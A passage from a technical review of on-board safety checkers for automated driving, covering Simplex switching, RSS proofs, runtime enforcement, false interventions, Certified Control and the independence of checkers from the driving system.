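These times fit within the 100-millisecond cycle, but the checker handles trajectories one after another, so ten five-second trajectories in the 30-car traffic jam could take nearly 400 milliseconds, or four cycles. A planner that produces many candidates in dense traffic would need a faster chip or a shorter list. The measurements exclude the time for receiving and decoding messages. The simulator supplied the exact position of every car, and Dinh and colleagues did not count missed dangers or false alarms. The tests show that a small, cheap chip can do the arithmetic in time, which matters because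 a simple chip is easier to certify than the powerful computer that runs the planner.

### Inside the planner or beside it

The same arithmetic can run as a check inside the planner. The planner tests its candidate trajectories before ranking them and uses the best one that passes, so passengers don't notice when a trajectory is rejected. But the check shares the planner's program, memory and processor. If the planner freezes, the check freezes too, and a developer who rewrites the planner may disable the check by accident.

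A separate on-board checker runs on its own chip or in a protected partition of a shared computer, so it can treat a missing plan as a failure. But it usually receives only the finished plan, which leaves it fewer alternatives if it rejects that plan. The IVEX checker eases this problem by receiving several candidates, but the risk analyser and the decider make the final choice. Both therefore belong to the trusted base, since a faulty decider could send a rejected trajectory to the brakes and steering. The checker of Hoffmann and colleagues similarly relies on other components to carry out the response it triggers.

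A car can have both kinds of check. If the planner keeps 25 metres where the separate checker requires 22, the checker will rarely have to intervene.

In a doer/checker design, also called commander/monitor, a complex component proposes an action and a simpler one approves or rejects it. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, describes a strict version. The commander does everything from processing sensor data to planning the trajectory. The monitor processes sensor data separately, with simpler software, and calculates the free space in which the car can drive without hitting anything. A final component passes the trajectory to the steering and brakes only if it lies entirely within the free space. Otherwise the component sends nothing, and the car switches to a backup system. The commander, the monitor's perception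 and the final check sit in separate regions of the system so that a fault in one cannot spread to the others. The design assumes that only one of them fails at a time.

A disagreement between the commander and monitor does not show which one is wrong. In the doer/checker design, the checker's objection always prevails. This rule is cautious only if the backup's action is safer than the rejected plan. If the backup brakes hard, wrongly rejecting a plan delays the car by a few seconds on an empty side street, but could cause a rear-end crash on a motorway.

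### The recovery region and the moment to switch

In Sha's Simplex design, the recovery region is the set of states from which the backup can still take over. The switching condition has to trigger before the car leaves that region.

Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and the fallback controller can brake at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds. The vehicle covers 6.0 metres during the delay and 33.3 metres while braking, so the recovery region ends 39.3 metres from the obstacle. A checker that runs every 0.1 seconds has to switch to the fallback earlier than that, because a faulty planner could accelerate at 2 m/s² between two checks. The vehicle would then travel 2.0 metres further and reach 20.2 m/s, and the fallback would need 40.1 metres to stop it. The checker therefore has to switch at any distance below 42.1 metres.

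This calculation depends on the brakes. If overheating limits them to 4 m/s², the switching distance rises to about 59 metres, and a car 50 metres from the obstacle is then outside the recovery region. Many vehicle components have protection mechanisms that restrict them before they suffer damage. Hoffmann and colleagues' software estimates how soon such a mechanism will act and adjusts the braking and acceleration values in RSS beforehand, so the car can widen its gap gradually while it still has full braking. In tests, monitoring the RSS rules took less than one percent of the platform's processing capacity, and simulations of overtaking demonstrated the adjustment.

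A moving obstacle or a crowded road makes the recovery region much harder to define. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends Simplex to such conditions with two sets of switching rules. One set covers signs of trouble inside the ADS, such as error messages or a difference between the planned and actual trajectory. The other covers dangerous traffic situations, such as following too closely or moving into a lane where another car is approaching. Because engineers cannot list every dangerous situation in advance, the software also estimates the risk over the next few seconds and compares it with a limit.

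A dangerous situation can arise even when the ADS has not failed, for example because another driver swerved. In that case Törngren and colleagues let the main system, which has better perception, make its own safety manoeuvre first. The simpler system takes over only if the main system does not begin the manoeuvre or breaks an internal rule while carrying it out. This avoids needless switching, but it uses time that the car may not have, and the recovery region has to be large enough to allow for the wait.

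The fallback must also be ready at the moment of the switch, so in this design it continuously analyses the traffic and plans a safe manoeuvre, even while the main system is driving. The main system monitors a regular signal from the fallback. If the signal stops, the car has lost its protection and should end the trip safely. Törngren and colleagues left building and testing the design to future work, along with whether the fallback could ever return control to the main system. They name the choice of switching rules as one of the main difficulties.

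### Shutting down or driving on

A fail-silent system stops sending commands when it detects a fault. The system is fail-safe if the vehicle then reaches a safe state, usually by stopping. A fail-operational system keeps driving after the fault, perhaps more slowly or only long enough to pull over.

NVIDIA's safety report ties the choice to the level of automation. At Level 2 a human driver supervises constantly, so the system can detect a failure and hand back control. At Levels 3 and 4 the system drives within its ODD, so it has to keep operating safely until the vehicle reaches a minimal-risk condition, such as standing on the hard shoulder. Törngren and colleagues explain that stopping on the spot may not be enough, because the car might be in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. To get out of either place, it needs sensors, computing power, steering and brakes that still work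 after the fault.

A German research project, VanAssist, tested a simpler fail-safe design on a parcel delivery van. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes an on-board monitor linked to a remote control centre. The monitor uses the van's speed and steering angle, rather than its planned trajectory, to calculate a zone covering the path it would need for braking. It then checks whether lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detects any points inside that zone. A second test measures the sharpness of the camera images to detect a blocked lens. If either test fails, the van makes an emergency stop.

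After the stop, only a human safety driver can release the brakes. A remote driver sees the camera images, the lidar points and the zone, and can then drive the van from the centre or restore one of two automated modes, full or limited. The limited mode has a smaller zone and a lower speed. In one planned scenario, the road narrows and the van stops because the walls lie inside its zone. The remote driver switches to the limited mode, and the van continues. Because the remote driver relaxes the envelope to get the van moving, the safety claim depends partly on that driver's judgement.

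Aniculaesei and colleagues tried the system on a model car in the laboratory and tested parts of it on a full-size vehicle on a track. The vehicle drove towards a stationary obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h. After the engineers adjusted the settings, it stopped at least one metre short across that range. It also drove several laps without stopping needlessly. To test the camera check, the engineers covered the lens with a cloth.

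These are early results at low speed. A car at 100 km/h needs 25 times the braking distance of a van at 20 km/h, and a zone that long contains far more objects that could trigger a stop. The safety rule covers only stationary obstacles, and the evaluation does not include error rates. Aniculaesei and colleagues call the monitor's reaction fail-operational when they describe the design but fail-safe in their conclusions. "Fail-safe" fits better, since they leave steering around an obstacle to future work.

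### Changing the plan instead of braking

Some unsafe plans need only a small correction. In *REDriver*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) built a checker that edits such plans. They placed it between the planner and the control software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source ADS, and gave it a formal version of Chinese traffic law.

REDriver scores each plan by how far it is from breaking a rule. For example, with a speed limit of 90 km/h and a planned maximum of 85, the score is 5. If the score is below a chosen threshold, REDriver finds the earliest point where this happens, calculates which quantity at that point most affects the score, and changes that quantity.

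In one worked example, the car approaches a traffic light that is about to turn red. The plan puts the car 8.15 metres before the stop line after six seconds. The red-light rule applies within two metres of the line, so the score is 6.15. This is below the threshold of 10, so REDriver moves that point of the plan back by 7.7 metres.

REDriver leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. The car would cover 3.3 metres between the fourth and sixth seconds and 16.6 metres between the sixth and eighth, so it would cross the stop line anyway. Sun and colleagues do not model how position, speed and steering depend on one another, because that would mean rebuilding the planner. They rely on the planner soon producing a new trajectory, which REDriver can edit again.

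They tested it in simulation at three junctions where Apollo often broke the traffic-light law, with 100 runs for each setting:

| Junction | Runs passed, Apollo alone | Runs passed, best threshold | Runs passed, threshold of 1.0 | Plans edited, best threshold | Plans edited, threshold of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 80 | 7% | 17% |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 35 | 4% | 43% |
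| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 43 | 8% | 52% |

At the first two junctions, Apollo had mostly failed because it stopped at green lights when it had room to pass. REDriver made it drive on, and the average trip through the double-lined junction fell from 71 to about 45 seconds. At the T-junction, heavy traffic sometimes led Apollo to issue a stop command. This command overrides the trajectory, so REDriver's edits to the trajectory had no effect in those cases.

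The results are good evidence that a checker can enforce complicated rules without stopping the car. They are weaker evidence that it makes the car safer, since the improvement came largely from getting a hesitant car to move. A checker that can only brake does harm mainly by stopping the car at the wrong time, but one that can send a car into a junction must also correctly detect whether the junction is clear. Sun and colleagues assume that the sensor data is accurate.

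On desktop computers, the plan check took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12. These times are not comparable with IVEX's, which were measured on a microcontroller.

### False interventions

REDriver did worse at a threshold of 1.0 because many good plans score exactly 1, and it began to correct them unnecessarily. At the single-direction junction, successful runs fell from 96 to 35. A checker that brakes can also intervene when nothing is wrong, which adds the risk of a rear-end crash.

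Even a very low error rate can produce many false interventions, because the checker runs so often. A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million raises a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the car brakes needlessly 0.036 times an hour, or about once in 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would brake needlessly 360 times a day. Cutting this to once a day would require a false alarm rate of one in 360 million checks.

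Real errors are correlated, since two checks a tenth of a second apart evaluate almost the same scene. If false alarms come in runs of ten, a car with the same error rate brakes needlessly about once every 280 hours. But a metal bridge that causes a radar error in one car may cause it in every passing car of that model, so some roads would have many more false interventions than average.

Waiting for a second alarm before braking would reduce needless braking to once in nearly 28 million hours if errors were independent, but only by half if half of all false alarms persisted into the next check. At 20 m/s, the car would also travel two metres during the wait, and engineers must add that distance to the envelope.

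Mehmed and colleagues trace many false alarms to a difference in precision. The monitor uses simpler software than the commander, so it draws a rougher and often larger outline around each object. If the planner leaves 30 centimetres beside a parked van and the monitor's outline extends half a metre too far on that side, the monitor rejects a safe path.

One proposal is to send the monitor's free space to the planner as well, so that it plans only within the area that both channels classify as free. The monitor should then accept the plan, and a formal proof on an abstract model confirms this. A faulty monitor could shrink this common area but could not add space that the commander classifies as occupied. The ride becomes less comfortable because the planner has to respect the monitor's rougher outlines. The two channels must also exchange data on a strict schedule, because they can disagree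 again if the monitor updates its free space after the planner has used it.

Noise in the sensor data can also cause needless stops. On the VanAssist test track, stray lidar points would have triggered such stops, so the engineers filtered the points by height and grouped nearby ones into objects. The height filter did not always separate the road surface from real obstacles. A filter strong enough to remove every stray point may also remove a small real object.

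A checker can also apply a correct rule to the wrong object. Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, tested a traffic-light monitor in simulation. It reacted in 40 to 65 milliseconds, well within their limit of 100, and detected every relevant light within 76 metres. At less than 25 metres, however, it had trouble telling the relevant light from others beside it. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 24 metres to stop, so by then the monitor has almost no time left to identify the relevant light.

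### Checkers in vehicles on the road

Waymo has published two posts describing the on-board checker in its driverless robotaxis. The more detailed one, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), describes the checker as a validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. It blocks any trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, explained such caution to Axios by saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

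The layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning techniques inspired by generative AI, so it is partly learned even if the limits it applies are fixed. Waymo's earlier post says that the company's foundation model, a large AI model that underlies its driving software, generates both trajectories and signals for validating them. The checker may therefore depend partly on the model whose output it checks. Neither post states how often the layer intervenes, how often it does so wrongly, or what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory.

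The Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, uses NVIDIA software with two parallel systems. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani describes one as an AI system that handles the whole task from sensing to driving, and the other as a conventional safety system. According to NVIDIA's product page, the conventional system has its own safety-certified perception and planning, so it does more than check a finished trajectory. Kani does not explain which system prevails when they disagree.

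The CLA was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025, but that award covers the whole car, including crash protection and features such as automatic emergency braking. It does not measure how often the conventional system catches the AI's errors. NVIDIA classes the car's automated driving as "Level 2++", meaning a human driver still supervises it. The CLA is therefore evidence that a parallel safety system can go into mass production, but not that such a system can replace a driver.

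NVIDIA offers a similar approach for robotaxis. It describes its Halos operating system as having rule-based functions that act as guardrails around AI models, and a software layer that isolates safety-critical functions from faults elsewhere. *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* pairs NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks" but does not specify them. Several partners announced robotaxi programmes on NVIDIA's vehicle platform in 2026, including Uber and Autobrains in Munich and Foxconn in Taiwan. These announcements show where NVIDIA expects its safety software to run, but they contain no results from driverless service.

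## Verifying an on-board checker

A developer who says an on-board checker keeps a car safe is claiming that the envelope rules prevent collisions as long as their assumptions hold, that the checker's code implements those rules, and that the assumptions hold on the road where the car is driving.

Each claim can fail while the other two are true. The published following-distance formula misses some collisions when the ego vehicle has better brakes than the car ahead, even when programmed correctly. A programmer can enter a speed in kilometres per hour where a correct formula expects metres per second. A correct program running a correct formula will accept too short a gap if it assumes braking at 6 m/s² when wet tyres allow only 4 m/s². Engineers can prove the rules and test or prove the code in advance, but they can check the assumptions only while the car is driving.

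### Proving the rules

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) treats each RSS rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The car must be able to check the condition from current measurements. For example, the condition might be a gap of more than 22 metres, and the response might be braking at 6 m/s² after at most half a second. Verifying the rule means proving that if the condition holds when the response begins, no collision happens before the car has stopped. With that proof, the car can use current measurements to check that the response will keep it safe over the next several seconds.

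For two cars in one lane, the proof starts from the same worst case as the following-distance formula. The gap shrinks whenever the ego vehicle is faster than the lead car. Because the lead car brakes harder, once the ego vehicle is faster it stays faster, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when the ego vehicle comes to rest. The proof then only has to show that the cars are apart at those two moments, which the RSS distance ensures.

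This step fails in Koopman and colleagues' example of an ego vehicle with better brakes, and Hasuo marks the braking assumption as crucial here. A written proof lets a critic find the step where an assumption enters and ask whether the assumption is true.

Hasuo extends the result to a whole trip. A car never collides if, at every moment, it either satisfies the condition of some proved rule or is carrying out a response that it began while the condition held. This is difficult to apply to a real ADS for two reasons. The ADS's planner combines numerical optimisation with machine learning, so proving that it always complies is hard. The developer also needs a proved rule for every driving situation, and there are a great many of them.

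To make the proofs more manageable, Hasuo and colleagues extended Floyd–Hoare logic, a method from the 1960s for proving programs correct. A statement in that logic has the form "if this condition holds before the program runs, that condition holds afterwards". They added equations of motion and a condition that must hold throughout, because a car could hit someone on the way and still park in the right place. If one manoeuvre always ends in a state from which the next can safely begin, the proofs of the two manoeuvres can be combined to cover the sequence. The group used this to derive a rule for pulling over across several lanes, and *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) builds on the same logic for junctions.

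### A proof around an unverified planner

The planner's complexity matters less if the proof can leave the planner out. Hasuo suggests using RSS within Simplex, so that the planner drives while an RSS condition holds and a simple controller carries out the proper response when the condition is about to fail. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, proved that this arrangement is safe. Their statements have the form A : [P] α [Q] : G, with these meanings:

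| Symbol | Meaning | Example with two cars in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| A | What the surroundings must do throughout | The lead car brakes no harder than the rule assumes |
| P | What must be true at the start | The gap is larger than the RSS distance |
| α | The program that drives the car | Brake until stopped |
| Q | What will be true at the end | The ego vehicle is standing still |
| G | What the program guarantees throughout | The ego vehicle stays behind the lead car |

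The proof requires two things of the switching condition. First, the guarantee G must hold as long as the condition holds. Second, at the instant the condition fails, the car must still be in a state that satisfies P for the simple controller, so that the simple controller's own proof applies from then on. If both are true, the whole system is safe however the planner chooses its actions, provided the car obeys the physical model, in which, for example, a car cannot skip a lane.

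The design also lets the planner take control back, which Törngren and colleagues had left open for their supervisor. This creates a new risk that the two controllers will pass control back and forth forever. The design by Eberhart and colleagues returns control only when the condition holds by a larger margin than the one that triggered the switch. They also show that a limit on the number of switches, or suitable time limits, ensures that the switching ends.

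The main example is a car that has to cross to the hard shoulder and stop at a set point. It has two fallback controllers. The first plans the lane changes and will reach the stopping point, but its proof assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or brakes, the second controller takes over with ordinary RSS braking. This controller guarantees only that the car will not collide, and its proof still assumes that nobody runs into the car from behind.

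Eberhart and colleagues tested the design in simulation with a research planner from Mazda. The ego vehicle never collided, and it reached the stopping point in every setting where the other cars did not brake. In one run it was travelling at 14 m/s among three cars travelling at 10 m/s, and had to stop 180 metres ahead. The first fallback controller was accelerating to merge in front of one car when another, which had started 30 metres ahead, braked. The second controller then braked the ego vehicle in its lane. When the other car stopped braking, the first controller resumed and completed the manoeuvre. In another run the other car braked for longer, which made merging in front unsafe, so the controller slowed the ego vehicle and merged behind.

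These simulations mostly test whether the program matches the proof, because they reproduce the situation that the proof describes. A real road would differ from that situation. For instance, the first fallback controller may act only while every other car's acceleration is exactly zero. A simulated car can meet this condition, but real measurements always contain some noise, so a version for the road would need a tolerance and a proof that allows for it.

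### Testing the code against the rules

A proof about a controller on paper does not rule out typing errors in the program that runs in the car. One way to look for such errors is to write the rules in a formal language and use software to check the car's behavior against them. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) did this in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*. They used signal temporal logic, a language for statements about measurements over time, with operators such as "always", "at the next sample" and "until".

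In this language, the car-following rule is roughly that whenever the gap is safe at one sample and unsafe at the next, both cars must keep to the proper response until the situation is safe again.

Like REDriver, the software scores by how much the car meets or breaks a rule, so a gap of 20 metres scores −2 if the rule requires 22. When two requirements must both hold, the software takes the lower score, and when a requirement must always hold, it takes the lowest score over the whole period. A negative result therefore means the car broke the rule at some point.

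Writing the rules this precisely exposed cases that the original definitions leave open. In RSS, the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last, the longitudinal or the lateral. The two practically never become unsafe at the same instant in continuous time, but a digital system takes samples, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues often found both becoming unsafe between one sample and the next. They decided to accept either response in that case. They also had to add a rule for cars that are already too close in both directions when the recording begins. Two programmers working from the original text could have settled these cases differently, each believing that they had implemented RSS.

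Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried their formulas on 29 recordings of real motorway traffic, averaging 48 cars each. In one recording, a car moved into another car's lane about 20 metres ahead of it. The gap was briefly long enough, then became too short again at 5.9 seconds. With an assumed response time of half a second, the rear car had to be braking at 4 m/s² or harder by 6.4 seconds, but it never braked that hard. The software returned a score of −7 and traced it to the braking requirement at 6.4 seconds. An engineer debugging a checker would also want to know which requirement failed and when.

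Each run of the software took an average of 21 milliseconds, for trajectories averaging 6.8 seconds. The results depended heavily on the parameters. In one busy recording, lengthening the response time from 0.5 to 2 seconds raised the number of violations from 204 to 606. A monitor of this kind can show that a program follows the rules for the chosen parameter values, but not whether those values are right.

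It also covers only recorded or simulated trips. Hekmatnejad and colleagues point out that other software can use the formulas to search for situations that break them. Such a search may find a bug that ordinary test drives miss, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that the program has no bugs. Work on formal languages for these rules continues. *MakSafe* (2026), for example, presents a framework for specifying and checking vehicle safety rules in both space and time.

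### Correcting commands while the car drives

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes software that edits the commands an adaptive cruise control sends to the car. It can suppress a command, delay it or insert one of its own, whereas a monitor that only reports violations leaves the faulty command in place.

The software uses a hybrid automaton, a model consisting of driving modes such as accelerating, cruising and braking, equations for how speed and distance change in each mode, and conditions for moving between modes. One further state represents failure. Before and between commands, the software calculates whether the car would leave the permitted range of its current mode. Earlier enforcement methods for such systems could act only at fixed clock ticks, but this one can also act between them.

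In one example, the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 95 metres behind a car moving at a constant 50 km/h, and must stay more than 10 metres away from it. A faulty controller issues acceleration commands that would eventually break this limit. The software delays the first command from 1.0 to 1.29 seconds because the model allows acceleration only when the gap is more than 100 metres. At 5.22 seconds the gap falls below 100 metres again, so the software inserts a command to hold the speed. It suppresses another acceleration command at 9.0 seconds and makes the ego vehicle slow down at 10.67 seconds. The ego vehicle stays within the limit, and the software takes an average of 4.67 milliseconds per command.

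Sarwar and colleagues also sketch a proof that the method keeps the car out of the failure state and passes on safe commands unchanged. The proof requires every acceptable state to have at least one available command that leads to another acceptable state, which is the same idea as Simplex's recovery region. The calculations are possible only for some classes of hybrid automata, so an engineer may have to simplify the model of the car to use the method.

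The evidence is a single 15-second simulation in which the lead car never changes speed. A real lead car could brake just after the software takes its once-a-second reading. If both cars were travelling at the same speed and the lead car braked at 8 m/s², the gap would shrink by four metres before the next reading. The software would have followed its model correctly, but the model would no longer match what was happening on the road. Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors and uncertain observations to future work.

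### Detecting when the model is wrong

*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof is about a mathematical model and applies to a real car only to the extent that the model describes the car adequately. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, is designed for this problem. It generates a monitor from the proved model, and the monitor checks during driving whether the car and its surroundings are still behaving as the model allows.

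Verification starts with a proof that if the car begins in an acceptable state, every sequence of events in the model keeps it safe. The model contains the controller's permitted choices and the physics of the car's motion. The monitor takes two successive sets of measurements and checks whether the model allows a change from the first to the second. If it does, the safety proof covers the new state as well. A theorem prover would take too long to do this check while the car is driving, so ModelPlex does the difficult reasoning in advance and reduces the check to a formula in ordinary arithmetic. The car then only has to insert the numbers. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) cites the central theorem, which guarantees that the resulting formula preserves safety.

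Suppose the proof for the following distance assumes that the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the lead car's speed falls from 20 to 19 m/s in a tenth of a second, it is braking at 10 m/s², and the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor also raises an alarm if the planner accelerates when the rule requires braking, or if the ego vehicle slows down less than it should for its braking command. A Simplex monitor mainly checks for unsafe control decisions, while a ModelPlex monitor also checks the assumptions about the road and the other cars, and comes with a proof of its own correctness.

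Measurement errors limit how quickly the monitor can do this. If each speed reading may be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the difference between two readings may be wrong by 0.2 m/s. Over a tenth of a second, a measured braking rate of 4 m/s² could therefore mean a true rate anywhere from 2 to 6 m/s². Over half a second, the range narrows to between 3.6 and 4.4 m/s², but a car at 20 m/s travels almost ten metres in that time. The 2018 work extends ModelPlex to systems that sensors can observe only in part, so the monitor can account for this uncertainty, but it cannot make the readings more precise.

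The alarm can also come too late. In the earlier example, a car follows at 30 metres on a wet road while its checker assumes braking at 6 m/s². The error becomes detectable only when the ego vehicle brakes hard. The monitor can then find it within about half a second, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. For slippery roads, the car also needs a forecast or an estimate of friction before it has to brake, as Koopman and colleagues proposed.

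Engineers must also decide what the car should do after an alarm. If they proved the fallback controller safe in the same model, the alarm means that the fallback has lost its guarantee too. Eberhart and colleagues partly address this problem with a second fallback that relies on weaker assumptions than the first. Once no assumptions are left to weaken, though, the car can only brake, with no guarantee that braking will help.

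Like any other checker that relies on the ADS's perception, the monitor can also miss hazards that perception misses. If perception fails to detect a lorry parked in the lane, the measured positions and speeds of all the other vehicles can still agree with the model.

### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, make perception the centre of their objection to on-board checkers. They argue that a checker, which they call a monitor, needs three properties:

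- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the planned action would be a safety risk.
- **Sensitive:** it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions, which means preventing collisions and not just making them less severe.

A checker can easily be sensitive by never letting the car move, or tolerant by never intervening. To be both, it has to distinguish real dangers from harmless objects, which takes sophisticated perception. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can verify such perception, because neural networks are very large and no precise specification exists to verify them against. Developers use machine learning to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like to a camera. Better proof tools would help with the size of the networks but would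 not supply the missing specification.

Existing systems illustrate the conflict. Automatic emergency braking uses radar and is fairly simple, but it may brake too late to prevent a collision, so it is not sensitive in this sense. An RSS checker that uses the car's full perception can be tolerant and sensitive, but its trusted base then includes the perception software, which is probably too complex to verify. Simplex has the same weakness, because its simple controller normally receives the same processed data as the complex one.

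Jackson and colleagues were initially attracted to giving the checker its own, simpler perception, but rejected the idea because of cases such as driving in snow, where lidar picks up reflections from snowflakes. Suppose a simple checker brakes when at least a tenth of the lidar points ahead are closer than the stopping distance. Heavy snow could trigger braking on an empty road, while a motorcycle that covers less than a tenth of the points would go unnoticed. Raising the threshold would reduce needless braking but miss more vehicles. An algorithm that recognises snow would solve the problem but make the checker much harder to verify. The rough outlines in the monitor of Mehmed and colleagues caused a similar conflict.

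These examples do not prove that the three properties are incompatible, and a simple sensor that reliably ignored snow would weaken the argument considerably. But the argument does mean that developers who describe their checker as simple need to show how often it brakes needlessly and what it misses.

### Making the planner supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues' own solution, Certified Control, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as does Sha's sorting example. The planner must send a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe and, if necessary, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines. The checker tests this evidence without perceiving the scene itself. If the evidence is not good enough, the checker blocks the action or replaces it with a safer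 one.

A faulty planner could produce false sensor readings that look real, so each sensor signs its data with a cryptographic code. The planner can still choose which readings to include, but the checker can detect any change to them. The trusted base still includes the sensors, the checker and the low-level controls, but no longer includes the planner or the main perception software.

For driving ahead in snow, the planner removes the lidar points that it takes for snowflakes and sends the rest. Each remaining point is physical evidence that the light had a clear path from the sensor to the place where it was reflected. The checker then tests three things:

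1. Every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
2. The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane ahead.
3. Neighbouring points are no further apart than a set limit.

If the planner misclassifies a fallen branch as snow and leaves out the branch's points, the checker finds a hole in the pattern and rejects the certificate. The checker only measures distances between points, so it does not have to distinguish snow from branches.

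Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a lidar scanner and a camera. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. When the snow filter had suitable settings and there was enough space ahead, the checker accepted the certificate, which is evidence of tolerance. They then altered the planner so it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The checker rejected the certificate and prevented the unsafe action, which is evidence of sensitivity. These were staged demonstrations without error rates.

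### What the proof covers

The checker has 32 lines of code. The part of the controller that filters the snow and builds the certificate has 2,162, almost 70 times as many. Two general-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of those lines, and the 98 written for the task are about three times the length of the checker. Counting the libraries is fair because they would have to be in the trusted base if the checker filtered the snow itself. The difference would be far larger for a real perception system with neural networks.

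The checker's size matters because proving code correct has taken a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines, whose proof took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. They proved their own 32 lines by hand. An earlier version of the checker also sorted the points. Requiring the planner to send them already sorted made the proof almost trivial and removed Python's sorting function from the trusted base. The model car ran the earlier version, which they describe as functionally indistinguishable from the one they proved.

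A second proof shows what the checker's tests guarantee about obstacles on the road. If points on a line are never more than 20 centimetres apart, and the first and last are within 20 centimetres of the ends, then any object on that line wider than 20 centimetres must cover at least one point. So if rows of lidar points pass the tests, no obstacle larger than the permitted spacing in both width and height can be closer than the stopping distance, because at least one point would have shown a shorter distance. Jackson and colleagues also used an automated theorem prover to check the statement about lines for rows of up to about 100 points.

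The two proofs together cover the rule and the code, which few other checkers can match. They leave several gaps:

- **Thin objects.** The guarantee applies only to obstacles that exceed the limits in both width and height, so a tall, thin pole can escape it.
- **Spacing of the lidar rows.** If the rows are two degrees apart, for example, they are 1.6 metres apart at a distance of 47 metres, and a child could stand between two of them. A stricter limit would not help, because the checker would then reject every certificate. The car would need a finer lidar.
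- **Harmless objects.** A paper bag and a falling rock of the same size leave the same hole in the pattern, so the checker stops the car for both.
- **Moving traffic.** The test requires the full stopping distance to be clear, as if everything ahead were standing still. In the earlier RSS example, that is 47 metres instead of 22. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS rules to the certificates, but the planner would then have to supply evidence of the other cars' speeds too.
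- **Signatures.** The model car did not sign its sensor data, so the experiment did not test the protection against invented readings. In separate timing tests, signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 milliseconds with a shared secret key and about half a second with RSA, a widely used public-key method.

The certificate also has to state where the lane is. A planner that puts the lane in the wrong place can prove that the wrong strip of road is clear. Jackson and colleagues therefore designed a second certificate, in which the checker tests whether the proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. On recorded drives, this checker caught several errors made by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Jackson and colleagues had not yet verified the checker, which uses image-processing algorithms.

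Certified Control also requires the planner to supply evidence for its commands. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands does not produce a list of lidar points to justify them, so the developer would have to add software that does. If a bug prevents the planner from assembling a good certificate, the checker stops the car even if the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they concede that this is harder to justify when the intervention is itself dangerous.

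## How independent an on-board checker is

Even a checker with flawless code gives no protection against a fault in the driving system that also corrupts the checker's inputs or stops its processor. Shared perception is an obvious source of such common-cause failures. Others are easier to overlook, such as relying on the same power supply or the same engineering assumptions about how hard other drivers brake.

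### What the ADS and its checker may share

| Shared item | Failure that could defeat both | Separation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Dirt or fog blocks the lidar that both use | Another sensor for the checker, preferably of a different type | More hardware, and more data to process and synchronise |
| Perception software | A neural network classifies a parked lorry as background | Different detection software for the checker | Cruder software, with more false interventions |
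| Map | The map lacks a new lane layout, so both place an oncoming car in the wrong lane | A checker that finds the lanes with its own camera | Errors where markings are worn or covered in snow |
| Power and computing hardware | A voltage drop restarts both computers | Separate supplies and processors | Price, weight and wiring |
| Assumptions about other drivers | Both allow for braking at 8 m/s², and the lead car brakes at 10 | More cautious values in the checker | Longer gaps or more interventions |
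| Training data | The data contains no overturned lorries, so both fail to recognise one | Different data, or no machine learning in the checker | A second round of collecting and labelling, or cruder perception |
| Company | One team misreads a requirement and builds the error into both | A checker from another supplier | Work to make the two systems compatible |

A second sensor of the same type protects against a broken unit, but not against weather that degrades both. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software or a combination of these. A cracked lens affects one camera, while fog affects both cameras and lidar, but radar much less. A minor collision that shifts the roof rack could spoil the calibration of every sensor on it. Possenti and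 colleagues also published software that adds 94 kinds of simulated fault to sensor data. Engineers could use it to test whether a fault that disables the ADS's perception also disables the checker.

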